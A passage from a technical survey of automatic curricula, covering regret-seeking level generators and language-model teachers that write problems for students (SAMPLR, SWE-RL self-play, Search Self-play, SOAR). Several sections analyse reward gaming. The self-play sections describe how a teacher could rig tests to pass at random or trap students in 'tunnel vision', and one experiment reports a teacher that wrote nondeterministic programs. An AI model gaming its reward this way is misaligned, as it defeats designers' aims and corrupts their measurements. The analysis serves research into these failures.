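The simplest correction takes away the teacher's control over the hidden fact. The teacher still chooses the rooms, but the right fruit is drawn at the true odds. This worked in the fruit task, where students of the corrected teacher got through more complicated layouts than the other students and always chose the banana when they reached the end. Students that trained on random levels averaged about 1.0, well short of 3.0, because they struggled to get through the rooms, and students of the uncorrected teacher did worst.

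### Training on ice without expecting it

Not letting the teacher set the hidden fact also has a drawback, which Jiang and colleagues show with a driving game. Any stretch of road may have black ice, which the driver can't see and on which the car can neither brake nor accelerate. On average, about 6 per cent of the road is icy. If ice appears only at that rate, the driver gets little practice on it. If the teacher adds more, the driver may come to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly on dry roads.

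Their method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy tracks but changes what the driver learns from them. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the road ahead, using the true odds and the ice the driver has met so far. For example, if four of the first ten stretches were icy, the right estimate for the rest is about 19 per cent, above the usual 6 but below the 40 per cent the driver has just seen. The driver acts on the teacher's track but learns from what its action would have led to in the second simulator. It therefore gets into many icy situations and learns the best response to each for a world where ice is rare.

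The table gives the average return over ten runs on copies of Formula One circuits.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Robust PLR, uncorrected | Robust PLR, ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the true odds of ice, SAMPLR only ties with the simpler correction. It does better on tracks with far more ice than usual, although none of the drivers did well at 60 per cent and above.

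The uncorrected teacher did worst in every row. Jiang and colleagues had worried that a curriculum full of ice would make drivers too cautious, but that was not the reason here, since the uncorrected teacher set less ice than random drawing did. Dry tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with the returns at stake, so dry tracks probably appeared to offer the most to gain. The size of the rewards therefore helps determine which conditions a regret-seeking teacher sets too often.

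SAMPLR needs the true odds and a simulator that can reset to any state. It also assumes that the teacher keeps setting every kind of level at least occasionally. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in their examples, where the teacher stops setting ordinary mazes altogether.

### A mouse that wants the corner

The same preference for high regret can also correct goal misgeneralization that ordinary training leaves in place, in which a student keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to look for cheese or simply to go to the corner, and the two behaviors look almost the same in training. If it learned to go to the corner, it will walk there competently even when the cheese is somewhere else.

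Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, divide levels into those that expose the wrong goal and those that don't. If 1 per cent of training levels expose it and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner instead of looking for the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could still produce this mouse, which may fail most of the time in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

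A regret-seeking teacher changes this because the mouse's regret is close to 1 on a level with the cheese elsewhere, so the teacher sets such levels until the mouse goes to the cheese. By the theorem, if the student can observe everything about the level and its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, then its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels. This holds however rare the levels that expose a wrong goal were in training. If the teacher falls short of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens by that amount.

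Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider students with a partial view, for whom irreducible regret returns. The guarantee loosens by the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst levels and that of the levels where the student ends up. With T-mazes in the set, it loosens by 1.0 for ordinary mazes, which are worth only 0.9, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. They suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

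The experiments used three environments. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, so the mouse might learn to seek dishes. In the third, the mouse opened chests, using up one key for each. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good habit. The exposing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the habit wasted time. Exposing levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the random draws, and all of the test levels.

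With random training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of levels in the corner and chest environments, or about 1 per cent in the dish environment, exposed the error. Students that pursued the wrong goal still did well on the usual levels and reached the corner or the dish on the test levels, so they had kept their skills.

Robust PLR and ACCEL did better than random training in most cases. In the corner environment, all versions learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels exposed the wrong one. The strongest version combined ACCEL with exact regret, which a graph algorithm computed for each level. It still learned the right goal in all three environments when only one level in 100,000 exposed the wrong one. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as random training, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the result. In the dish environment,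 when exposing levels were very rare, random training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based versions did after 200 million.

### Where the teacher missed the wrong goal

The theorem assumes that the teacher can set any level, but the teachers in the experiments depended on the levels that random generation produced. ACCEL could edit those levels by moving the walls and the mouse, but not the cheese. When the random draws included no levels that would expose the wrong goal, neither method had any to select, and the mouse learned that goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL found exposing levels by itself and the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

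In the chest environment, ACCEL with a poor regret estimate did worse than random training. The estimate was the best return any attempt had achieved on the level, minus the student's current average. When chests are few, a student that is busy collecting keys is unlikely to get a high return by luck, so its best return stays close to its average and the estimated regret stays near zero on the levels where the true regret is large. ACCEL also did worse than Robust PLR, probably because its edits produced more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable systems should make better teachers and so be better at finding exposing levels, but this result suggests that the argument holds only if the regret estimate improves too.

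With a minimax teacher, about 80 per cent of the stored corner levels had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, and the students failed even on the usual levels.

All of this depends on the designer's reward being right on the rare levels. If it is wrong there, the teacher will find those levels just as readily and train the student on the mistake.

### The same mouse without a view of the cheese

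A hypothetical variation on the mouse example shows how close these outcomes are to each other. The cheese is worth 1. It is in the corner in 99 per cent of levels and at one other spot in the rest, and the mouse has time to visit only one of the two spots.

If the mouse can see the cheese, a regret-seeking teacher sets the rare levels, the mouse learns to look, and its regret falls to zero everywhere. If lids cover both spots, a mouse that always goes to the corner still has a regret of 1 on the rare levels, so the teacher sets those until the mouse changes its behaviour. The smallest worst-case regret is 0.5, which the mouse reaches by picking a spot at random. It then finds the cheese half the time, compared with 99 per cent when it always went to the corner. If some other levels have visible cheese worth 0.4, the teacher gets more reward from the lidded levels and never sets the others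 at equilibrium, so the mouse may not learn to collect that cheese.

Better estimates of regret would help the mouse that can see, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues call for them. But with the lids on, better estimates would only make the teacher more likely to set levels from which the mouse can't learn anything. Beukman and colleagues think imperfect estimates are one reason earlier benchmarks escaped stagnation, and they expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve. A teacher rewarded for progress would be less exposed to it. With the lids on, the mouse's chances of finding the cheese in the corner and at the other spot always add up to 1, so a teacher rewarded for changes in their sum would get no reward for setting either level.

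## Language models that set problems of intermediate difficulty

A regret-seeking teacher needs an estimate of the best score anyone could get on a task, and no such estimate exists for a mathematics problem that a language model has just written. It is easier to let the student try the problem several times and count the successes. Most language-model teachers are therefore rewarded based on the solve rate, the share of the student's attempts that succeed, and the reward is highest when this rate is low but not zero. The student has little left to learn from a problem it always solves, and a problem it never solves may be impossible or badly worded.

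One round of training usually goes like this:

1. A language model gets a prompt that asks for a new problem, and writes one. In this role it is the teacher.
2. An automatic check discards malformed or invalid problems.
3. The student makes several attempts at the problem, typically between five and sixteen.
4. Each attempt earns the student a reward if its answer counts as correct.
5. The solve rate over these attempts determines the teacher's reward.
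6. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the next round begins.

In most of these systems, one network is both teacher and student, under different prompts. Training the teacher therefore also changes the student, and the problems the network writes will change as the student improves, even if nothing rewards that change.

### Goals that take some effort

Before the principle was used with language models, *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) applied it to small grid worlds with keys, doors and chests, where an agent may get no reward until it completes a long chain of actions. The teacher picks a tile based on the starting layout, and the student has to change what is on that tile, for instance by stepping on it, picking up a key or opening a door. Unlike the teacher in asymmetric self-play, this teacher doesn't have to reach the goal first, so it can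 pick tiles that the student can't reach.

The teacher learns from a single attempt at each goal. It therefore uses the number of steps $t^+$ that the student needed, which counts as zero if the student never got there:

$$r^T = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } t^+ \ge t^* \\ -\beta & \text{if } t^+ < t^* \end{cases}$$

With a threshold $t^*$ of 10, the teacher receives a reward of $\alpha$ for a goal that takes the student 15 steps, and a penalty of $\beta$ for a goal that takes 4 steps or that the student never reaches. The threshold goes up by one whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take more steps than the threshold. A fixed threshold also led to harder and harder goals in early experiments, but Campero and colleagues had to choose it carefully for each environment.

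Both agents also got the environment's own reward when the student completed the real task. In 114 experiments on six tasks, this method was the only one to earn any of that reward on some of the hardest tasks. The teacher had an entropy bonus to keep its goals varied. Campero and colleagues also tried rewarding it for goals it had seldom set before, but this didn't improve the results and they dropped it.

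### Where the correct answer comes from

In a grid world, the simulator can check whether the student reached the goal, but a newly written problem has no verified answer, so there is no way to count the student's successes.

Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using code. A single model proposes small programming tasks and learns by solving them, and running the code supplies the correct answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop on the same design, with a language model of 4 billion parameters. The teacher writes a Python function and an input, and the student predicts what the function prints. When the loop worked, the student's accuracy on held-out programs rose from 14 to 71 per cent. The student also got better at working out an input from an output and at writing code, neither of which the loop trained directly.

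R-Zero, also from 2025, covers mathematics and general reasoning, where answers often can't be checked by running code. The student therefore answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The teacher loses reward for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The student trains on problems that it solves some of the time.

The best available comparison comes from the paper on a rival system, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). It trained the same two starting models with each system and averaged their scores over tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. R-Zero raised the smaller model's average from 44.9 to 49.6 and the larger one's from 50.7 to 55.0. These are R-Zero's best results, from the second round of training, after which its scores declined.

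One possible cause is the majority vote. If a student makes nine attempts at a problem and all its wrong attempts contain the same mistake, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time when each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but only 27 per cent of the time when each has a 40 per cent chance. When the majority is wrong, the student is rewarded for the mistake, and the measured solve rate makes the problem look like one it can mostly solve. If the wrong answers vary, they do less harm, because the correct answer can still be the most common. But a teacher that looks for harder problems pushes the student towards those on which the vote is least reliable.

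Chu and colleagues replace the vote with a judge, a second model that scores answers and trains alongside the other two. The averages rose to 54.4 and 58.6, and the smaller model was still improving after ten rounds. When the judge was kept fixed, progress stopped after about three rounds and the smaller model ended 1.7 points lower. The comparison with R-Zero isn't quite equal, because the judge was a ready-made scoring model with 8 billion parameters, which gave the training loop outside information that R-Zero lacked.

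*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) also used a majority vote. The teacher earned a reward of 1 if the student's answers partly agreed, and 0 if they were all the same or all different. In the arithmetic version, the teacher started with problems like 563 + 247 − 189 and by the twentieth step was writing problems like 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111.

| Test | Before training | Self-play | Reward for answer format only |
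|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Programming problems | 32.0% | 39.1% | not tested |

The gain in multiplication is clear. The linear equations test had just 100 questions, and most of the gain there also appeared when the reward depended only on the format of the answer. The gain in programming is about nine problems out of 123.

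The programming version also shows how easily an all-or-nothing reward can go wrong. The teacher writes five tests for each problem and is rewarded if the student's program passes some of them but not all. A teacher that writes four sound tests and one faulty one would get the full reward every time, because a correct program would pass exactly those four. Further practice on the problem would never lower the teacher's reward.

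### Which solve rate earns the most

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual reward, adapted from Absolute Zero. The teacher removes or changes code in a real software project so that some of the project's tests fail, then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The student gets the damaged project and the missing tests and must repair the code. The same 32-billion-parameter model plays both roles.

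If $s$ is the share of the student's eight attempts that succeed, the teacher earns

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails an automatic check} \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - (1+\alpha)\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. A bug that the student fixes once in eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. The reward rises as the solve rate falls, then drops to −0.8 at zero.

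It looks as if the teacher should aim for a solve rate just above zero. But a bug that the student fixes once in a hundred attempts will almost always go unfixed in eight, and so earn −0.8. Wei and colleagues plot the expected reward and read off a best solve rate of around 0.2. The exact value, which they don't derive, takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the student's true chance of fixing the bug and $G$ the number of independent attempts. The formula $1-(1+\alpha)s$ already gives $-\alpha$ at $s=1$, so only the case of no successes needs a correction. That case has probability $(1-p)^G$ and pays $1+\alpha$ less than the formula would. The expected reward is therefore

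$$R(p) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\,p - (1+\alpha)(1-p)^G$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $G(1-p)^{G-1} = 1$, so the best solve rate is

$$p^* = 1 - G^{-1/(G-1)}$$

For eight attempts this is 0.26, close to the value from the plot.

| True solve rate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, eight attempts | −0.80 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.35 | −0.80 |

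The size of the penalty, $\alpha$, drops out of the formula for $p^*$. The number of attempts doesn't:

| Attempts per problem | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate that earns the most | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

A designer who uses 64 attempts to measure the solve rate more precisely also rewards the teacher for problems that the student solves one time in sixteen. This calculation doesn't take into account how students learn. The learnability score $p(1-p)$ that Rutherford and colleagues used avoids this problem. Its expected value when estimated from $G$ attempts is $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, which peaks at a solve rate of one half for any $G > 1$.

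### How a capable teacher could stop the student from learning

In chess, both players try to win the same game, and when one improves, the other faces a harder task. Wei and colleagues argue that a game between a teacher who sets problems and a student who solves them is different. They describe two ways a sufficiently capable teacher could hold the solve rate at its best value indefinitely while the student learned nothing useful.

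The first is to make success random. If the teacher can write the tests, it can write one that passes with probability $p^*$ whatever the student does. Requiring tests to be deterministic doesn't prevent this, because a test can compute a random-looking number from the text of the student's program and use it to decide whether to pass. The result is then fixed for each program but varies between attempts. Requiring the original, undamaged code to pass doesn't help either, because the test can check for that code and always pass it. If the teacher can't touch the tests, it can plant the random failure in the project itself and scramble the rest of the code until the student can't find it, in which case the student does best by changing nothing.

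With eight attempts and $p^* = 0.26$, such a teacher would earn 0.37 on average in every round. This case resembles the coin-flip level from the earlier discussion of learnability, except that the teacher designs the coin flip and sets its probability of heads.

The second way needs no trickery. The teacher finds one dimension of difficulty and adjusts it to keep pace with the student. If long multiplication is hard for the student, the teacher can lengthen the numbers whenever the student improves, and no student learns to multiply numbers of unlimited length. Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision teacher. It could also string together several problems of medium difficulty and require the student to get them all right. A made-up example shows how far this can go:

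| Student's success on one link | Links in the chain | Solve rate for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 13 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 135 | 0.26 |

The student gets very good at one kind of problem while the teacher's reward hardly changes. The teacher stops at a chain length that the student sometimes manages, whereas the regret teacher that Gur and colleagues analysed builds the longest chain it can. But this teacher has no reason to try a different kind of problem.

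### What the bug-writing teacher did

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues add that even a very capable teacher may not find them if it doesn't know how its training works. They observed a simpler failure. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the teacher's bugs shrank to one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and students trained on them improved less than the others.

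Wei and colleagues describe these bugs as trivial. The teacher probably wrote them because a model with no other instructions defaults to easy bugs, and the reward was too weak to change the habit. Reward gaming is a less likely explanation, because a bug that the student always fixes earns the teacher −0.8. A better prompt worked. One version told the teacher to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. Another also had it undo past changes from the project's history. Mixing the two gave the best results.

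With this setup, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on human-written bug reports and tests from the same projects. The standard error of the comparison on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, much smaller than the overall gain. Both benchmarks use ordinary-language descriptions of bugs, which the student never saw in self-play, so it had learned more than the format of its training problems.

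To test what the solve rate contributed, Wei and colleagues trained a second teacher that earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other, regardless of how the student did. Its students ended up almost as good as the first teacher's. The researchers suspect that one noisy number per bug gives the teacher too little information about what made the bug hard. The expected reward is also fairly flat near its peak, as the table shows between 0.2 and 0.26.

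Even without the solve-rate reward, the curriculum adapted to the student because teacher and student share a network. Wei and colleagues found that a student trained only on bugs collected from earlier runs did worse than one trained with self-play, and that training only the teacher made the model worse at repairing code. So it helped to train on fresh bugs written by the current model, but the reward for intermediate difficulty added very little.

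Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in a different subject in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their teacher writes planning problems, such as how a factory should divide its resources, as sets of equations and inequalities that standard software can solve. It earns reward if the problem has a solution, its own code finds that solution, and the problem has a rich structure, with many constraints that share variables. They report better results with this reward than with one based on the student's solve rate. The solve rate is still used to identify problems that the student finds moderately hard, which determine what structure the teacher should aim for next.

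### A small penalty that stopped the questions

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, trained a model to answer questions with a search engine. The teacher receives an answer, such as Castle Drogo, and searches for facts that lead to it. It then writes a question from those facts, for example one asking for a castle in Devon by an architect who also worked on a certain garden. The student gets five attempts, and the teacher earns $1 - s$, where $s$ is the student's solve rate. A solve rate of zero carries no penalty, so an unanswerable question would earn the most.

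A check before the student's attempts prevents this. A model gets the question together with the documents that the teacher found, and must answer correctly without searching. The check has a loophole. A teacher that has read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those five biographies but hopeless for a student who has the whole encyclopaedia to search. Lu and colleagues closed the loophole by mixing unrelated documents in with the teacher's, and found that adding four worked best.

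The table gives average scores on the tests that need one fact and on those that need several.

| Check | Simple questions | Questions that combine facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Teacher's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Plus four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Plus seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The full method raised a small base model's average score on seven question sets from 22.3 to 48.7, and that of an instruction-tuned version from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the student, on questions from a fixed teacher, raised the instruction-tuned model's average to 44.2. That student soon solved about 90% of the questions, and its scores on other tests rose and then fell as it overfitted. When the teacher trained too, the student's success rate in the game dipped later in training because the questions had become harder.

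Lu and colleagues then changed the teacher's reward for a question that failed the check from 0 to −0.1. The teacher's output became more and more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The student's reward still rose, because with hardly any new questions coming in, it practised the same old ones until it knew them. The student's reward alone was therefore a misleading measure of how well training was going.

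Their explanation is that the penalty starts a vicious circle. The teacher's update multiplies the reward by the direction that makes its last output more likely, so a reward of zero changes nothing, while −0.1 makes that output less likely. In a normal run, almost none of the first questions passed the check, and the share rose to about half by the end. With the penalty, nearly every early update therefore pushed the teacher away from what it was doing without showing it what to do instead. Its outputs became more random, so more of them failed and were penalized, which made later outputs more random still.

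The collapse is therefore a weakness of one combination of penalty and learning rule, not of penalties in general. The teacher in J-Zero loses a full point for a malformed problem, yet its training kept going for ten rounds. Its learning rule subtracts the batch's average reward, so the better problems become more likely even when every reward in the batch is negative. Lu and colleagues also never emptied the store of old questions during their test, which made it easier for the student to overfit. In their main runs they emptied it every ten steps.

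### Filtering the problems or correcting the reward

In the loop that Pu and colleagues built, the teacher may write bad problems, and the student may be rewarded for bad answers. They varied these two faults separately.

A filter either admitted only programs that ran and printed the same output twice, or let through everything the system could read. The student was rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts, so that an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 0.75. The teacher always earned 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either the real output or the output the teacher had claimed. Each experiment ran once with Python and once with a toy language that the model had never seen, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

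| Teacher's solve rate based on | Student's reward based on | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | on | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | on | 67% | 63% |
| Teacher's claim | Agreement | on | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Teacher's claim | Real output | off | 0.6% | 58% |
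| Real output | Agreement | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Teacher's claim | Agreement | off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the filter mattered more than a correct reward. With the filter, a student that got no information about whether its answers were right became almost as good as one that did. A student trained without the filter ended far below where it had started, even with a correct reward.

The two kinds of student failed in different ways. Students rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, they agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. They can do this even when a problem has no clear answer, so bad problems can earn more reward than good ones.

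The students rewarded for the real output failed because the teacher began to write programs whose output depended on Python's internal randomisation, on how decimal numbers display or on side effects. This is a crude version of the random success that Wei and colleagues describe, and it occurred in practice with a model of modest size. It is hard to say whether the teacher learned this from its reward or drifted into it, but a reward of 1 minus the solve rate does nothing to discourage it.

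Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is enough to keep training stable and that no reward they tested is enough without it. The toy-language results support a narrower claim. Students trained there with the correct reward but no filter stayed close to their starting level, because the language can't produce ambiguous problems. The test had only 150 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and the modest gains with the filter are not far outside the noise. The results do clearly show that students collapse when they learn from agreement alone.

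Counterintuitively, a student trained with the agreement reward collapsed faster when its teacher had access to real outputs. Pu and colleagues think that such a teacher writes cleaner problems, on which all the student's attempts more easily converge on one answer. Nothing in training then favours the correct answer.

Other runs used a filter that let some bad programs through. When it let through 5 per cent of them from the start, accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent, but the students' agreement had already begun to drift away from the truth. Accuracy was 65 per cent at 20 per cent leakage and close to zero at 40 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, an average that included other, easier tests still looked normal. In a separate run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent, and some 300 steps later accuracy was 42 per cent instead of 67. This is hard to reconcile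 with the small drop at 5 per cent leakage in the first experiment, and may partly reflect differences between runs.

Even with a strict filter, training ran out of new problems. The student learned quickly for about 160 steps while the teacher contributed new problems, then more slowly from old ones, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then, less than 1% of the teacher's problems entered the training pool. Loosening the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside sources.

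### How well the remedies work

Checks have the best evidence behind them. Removing them made results worse in both the search and the Python experiments. The bug-writing teacher's problems had to pass several checks: the tests had to pass on the original project, some had to fail after the teacher's changes, and every changed file had to contribute to the failure. But a check catches only the failures that someone anticipated. Running a program twice exposes random output, but a program that prints a hash of its input would pass because the hash is the same each time. No student could work out that hash by reasoning, so a teacher rewarded with 1 minus the solve rate would receive the maximum reward.

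The remedy that Wei and colleagues stress most is real material. They argue that a person with nothing but a Python interpreter might master every detail of the language, but not the knowledge in actual software projects, which doesn't follow from the rules of Python. Their best teacher drew on the history of real projects. The search teacher worked from a list of 50,000 answers, and the subjects of its questions stayed balanced throughout training, probably because the list was balanced. Lu and colleagues took these answers from public question sets, including the training portions of two of the seven sets they tested on. People had therefore already decided what was worth asking about, so the claim that the method needs no supervision is somewhat overstated.

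Reward terms that encourage variety have less evidence behind them. The bonus for new goals did not help AMIGo. R-Zero and J-Zero both penalise repetition by comparing the wording of problems in a batch. This catches near-copies, but a teacher could still set the same calculation about apples, train tickets and salaries. None of these results isolates the penalty's contribution.

The last remedy is to avoid training the teacher too far. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping it close to what its instructions ask for, so that it learns to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty without reaching the tunnel. Their runs lasted 150 steps. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language, because two copies that only need to understand each other can drift into a private shorthand.

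This is sensible, but it gives up the benefit of continued training. Self-play in board games became famous because more training kept making the players better. Here the designers have to stop the teacher before it gets good at earning its reward, and nobody has shown how to tell when to stop. Since the solve rate added so little in their own comparison, a designer who takes this advice might do just as well with a teacher rewarded only for valid problems.

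Like regret, these rewards depend on how the student does before it learns from the problem. Experiments with a system called SOAR compared an intrinsic reward, computed only from the teacher's own problems, with a grounded reward, measured on real problems that the teacher doesn't control.

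## Language models paid for a student's improvement after training

Reinforcement learning stalls on problems that a language model never solves. The usual learning rule compares each attempt with the average of the attempts on the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this occurs by having gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, try each of about 78,000 public mathematics problems eight times. On 88 per cent of them, the model succeeded every time or failed every time.

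Training on easier problems could help a model learn to solve hard ones, but a solve rate can't show which easier problems help. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAR, a system that measures this directly. The student trains briefly on the teacher's problems, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on real problems that the student had always failed. The teacher never sees those problems.

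### One round of SOAR

The teacher and the student both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. After that they are separate networks, so training the teacher doesn't change the student.

To find hard problems, the team let the model try each problem 128 times and kept those it never solved. That left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH and 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP, two collections of competition problems. Half of each set supplies the teacher's reward and the other half is for the final test. A round then goes like this:

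1. The teacher gets the same prompt every time, which asks for a mathematics problem with its answer. It writes 256 of them. A program discards output in the wrong format and asks for more, but nothing checks whether the answers are right.
2. The program divides the problems into four sets of 64.
3. Four copies of the student train separately on each set, for 10 updates with 8 problems each. A copy earns reward mainly for matching the teacher's answer.
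4. All 16 trained copies, and the student as it was before, answer the same 64 hard problems.
5. A set's reward is the average gain in accuracy of its four copies. All 64 problems in the set share it.
6. The teacher's update makes the problems in the better sets more likely.
7. The program deletes the trained copies, and the next round begins with the same student as before.

The reset has one exception, which Sundaram and colleagues call a promotion. When the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy that trained on the best set becomes the new starting student. They choose the copy with the median gain among the four, which makes them less likely to pick a lucky run. From then on, the teacher is rewarded only for improving on the promoted student.

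An average gain of 0.01 is less than one extra problem out of 64, so the teacher learns from very small differences. In one run on HARP, the reward fluctuated until about round 18, then rose until the first promotion around round 27. The reward then fell because the promoted student had less to gain from the same kind of problem, and the second promotion came around round 86. No run had more than four promotions in its 200 rounds.

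### Why no gradient passes through the student's training

Let $\phi$ be the teacher's parameters, $\theta$ the student's, $X$ a set of problems and $D$ the hard problems that supply the reward. The two loops form one nested objective:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \pi_\phi}\Big[R\big(\pi_{\theta'(X)},\, D\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta'(X) = \text{RL-update}(\theta, X)$$

The teacher looks for parameters whose problem sets raise the reward $R$, and the condition on the right describes the student's whole round of training. Optimising this exactly would require calculating how a small change in a problem alters the student's first update, how that alters the second, and so on up to the final score. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is also difficult with text because a word can't change by a small amount.

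In *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), Such, Rawal and colleagues trained a teacher that produced images instead of text. A new student network trained on the images for a few steps and then took a test on real ones. The teacher learned from the exact gradient of the test error, backpropagated through all of those steps. Its objective didn't require realistic images, and the ones it produced didn't look realistic, but students trained on them could still classify real images.

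SOAR treats the student's training as a black box that returns a number. If $R_k$ is the reward of set $k$, the teacher's update uses

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

and raises or lowers the probability of every problem in the set in proportion to $A_k$. For example, if the four sets earn 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, the values of $A_k$ are about 0.027, 0, −0.013 and −0.013. The only gradient needed is that of the teacher's own word probabilities, however long the student trains.

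The four values of $A_k$ always add up to zero, and Sundaram and colleagues prove that this keeps the update correct when the program discards malformed problems and samples again. The program therefore doesn't need the kind of penalty for malformed problems that caused a collapse in Search Self-play.

The drawback is that 256 problems share four rewards, so a useless problem in a good set gets the same reward as the useful ones. Telling them apart takes many rounds of sampling.

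### How much the students improved

In the main test, a fresh student trained on the teacher's problems and the hard problems from the reward half. It then made 32 attempts at each problem in the other half. The table gives the percentage of these problems that it solved at least once.

| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
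| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts per update | 12.4 | not tested |
| Plus 128 problems from teachers with an intrinsic reward | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Plus 128 problems from trained SOAR teachers | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Plus the problems that led to promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Plus 128 real problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Plus all 6,750 training problems from MATH | 22.0 | 16.2 |

The questions that led to promotions, between 128 and 256 per run, added 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (before rounding) to what direct training achieved. These gains were three quarters of what the full MATH training set added on MATH and half of what it added on HARP. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection that played no part in the teacher's reward. Students trained with questions from the MATH runs solved 10.6 per cent of its hard problems, and those trained with questions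 from the HARP runs solved 12.0 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent after direct training.

Accuracy on a single attempt at the MATH problems rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. The untrained model's 7.5 per cent shows that it could already solve some of these problems. A model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. SOAR made rare successes more common, but it isn't clear that the student gained an ability it had entirely lacked.

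Sundaram and colleagues trained four teachers on each benchmark, but the promotion problems in the table come from only two runs per benchmark, chosen from those with several promotions. The row for trained SOAR teachers uses all four, so it is the fairer estimate. Its result is the same as the promotion problems' on MATH and about a point lower on HARP. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the 18.9 on MATH.

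Some problem sets from the untrained teacher worked as well as the trained teacher's. Training mainly made the teacher produce good sets more reliably on MATH and HARP, while on OlympiadBench the trained and untrained teachers gave similar results. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving hard problems, so it had learned something about which problems help a student without learning to solve the hard ones.

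Each SOAR run on a 3-billion-parameter model used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, and produced at most 256 promotion problems. Training a fresh student takes about 96 GPU-hours. The control with four times as many attempts shows that a moderate amount of extra computation isn't enough to make direct training work, but it still used far less computation than SOAR. If someone already has 128 suitable problems, using them takes much less computation and, on MATH, works better.

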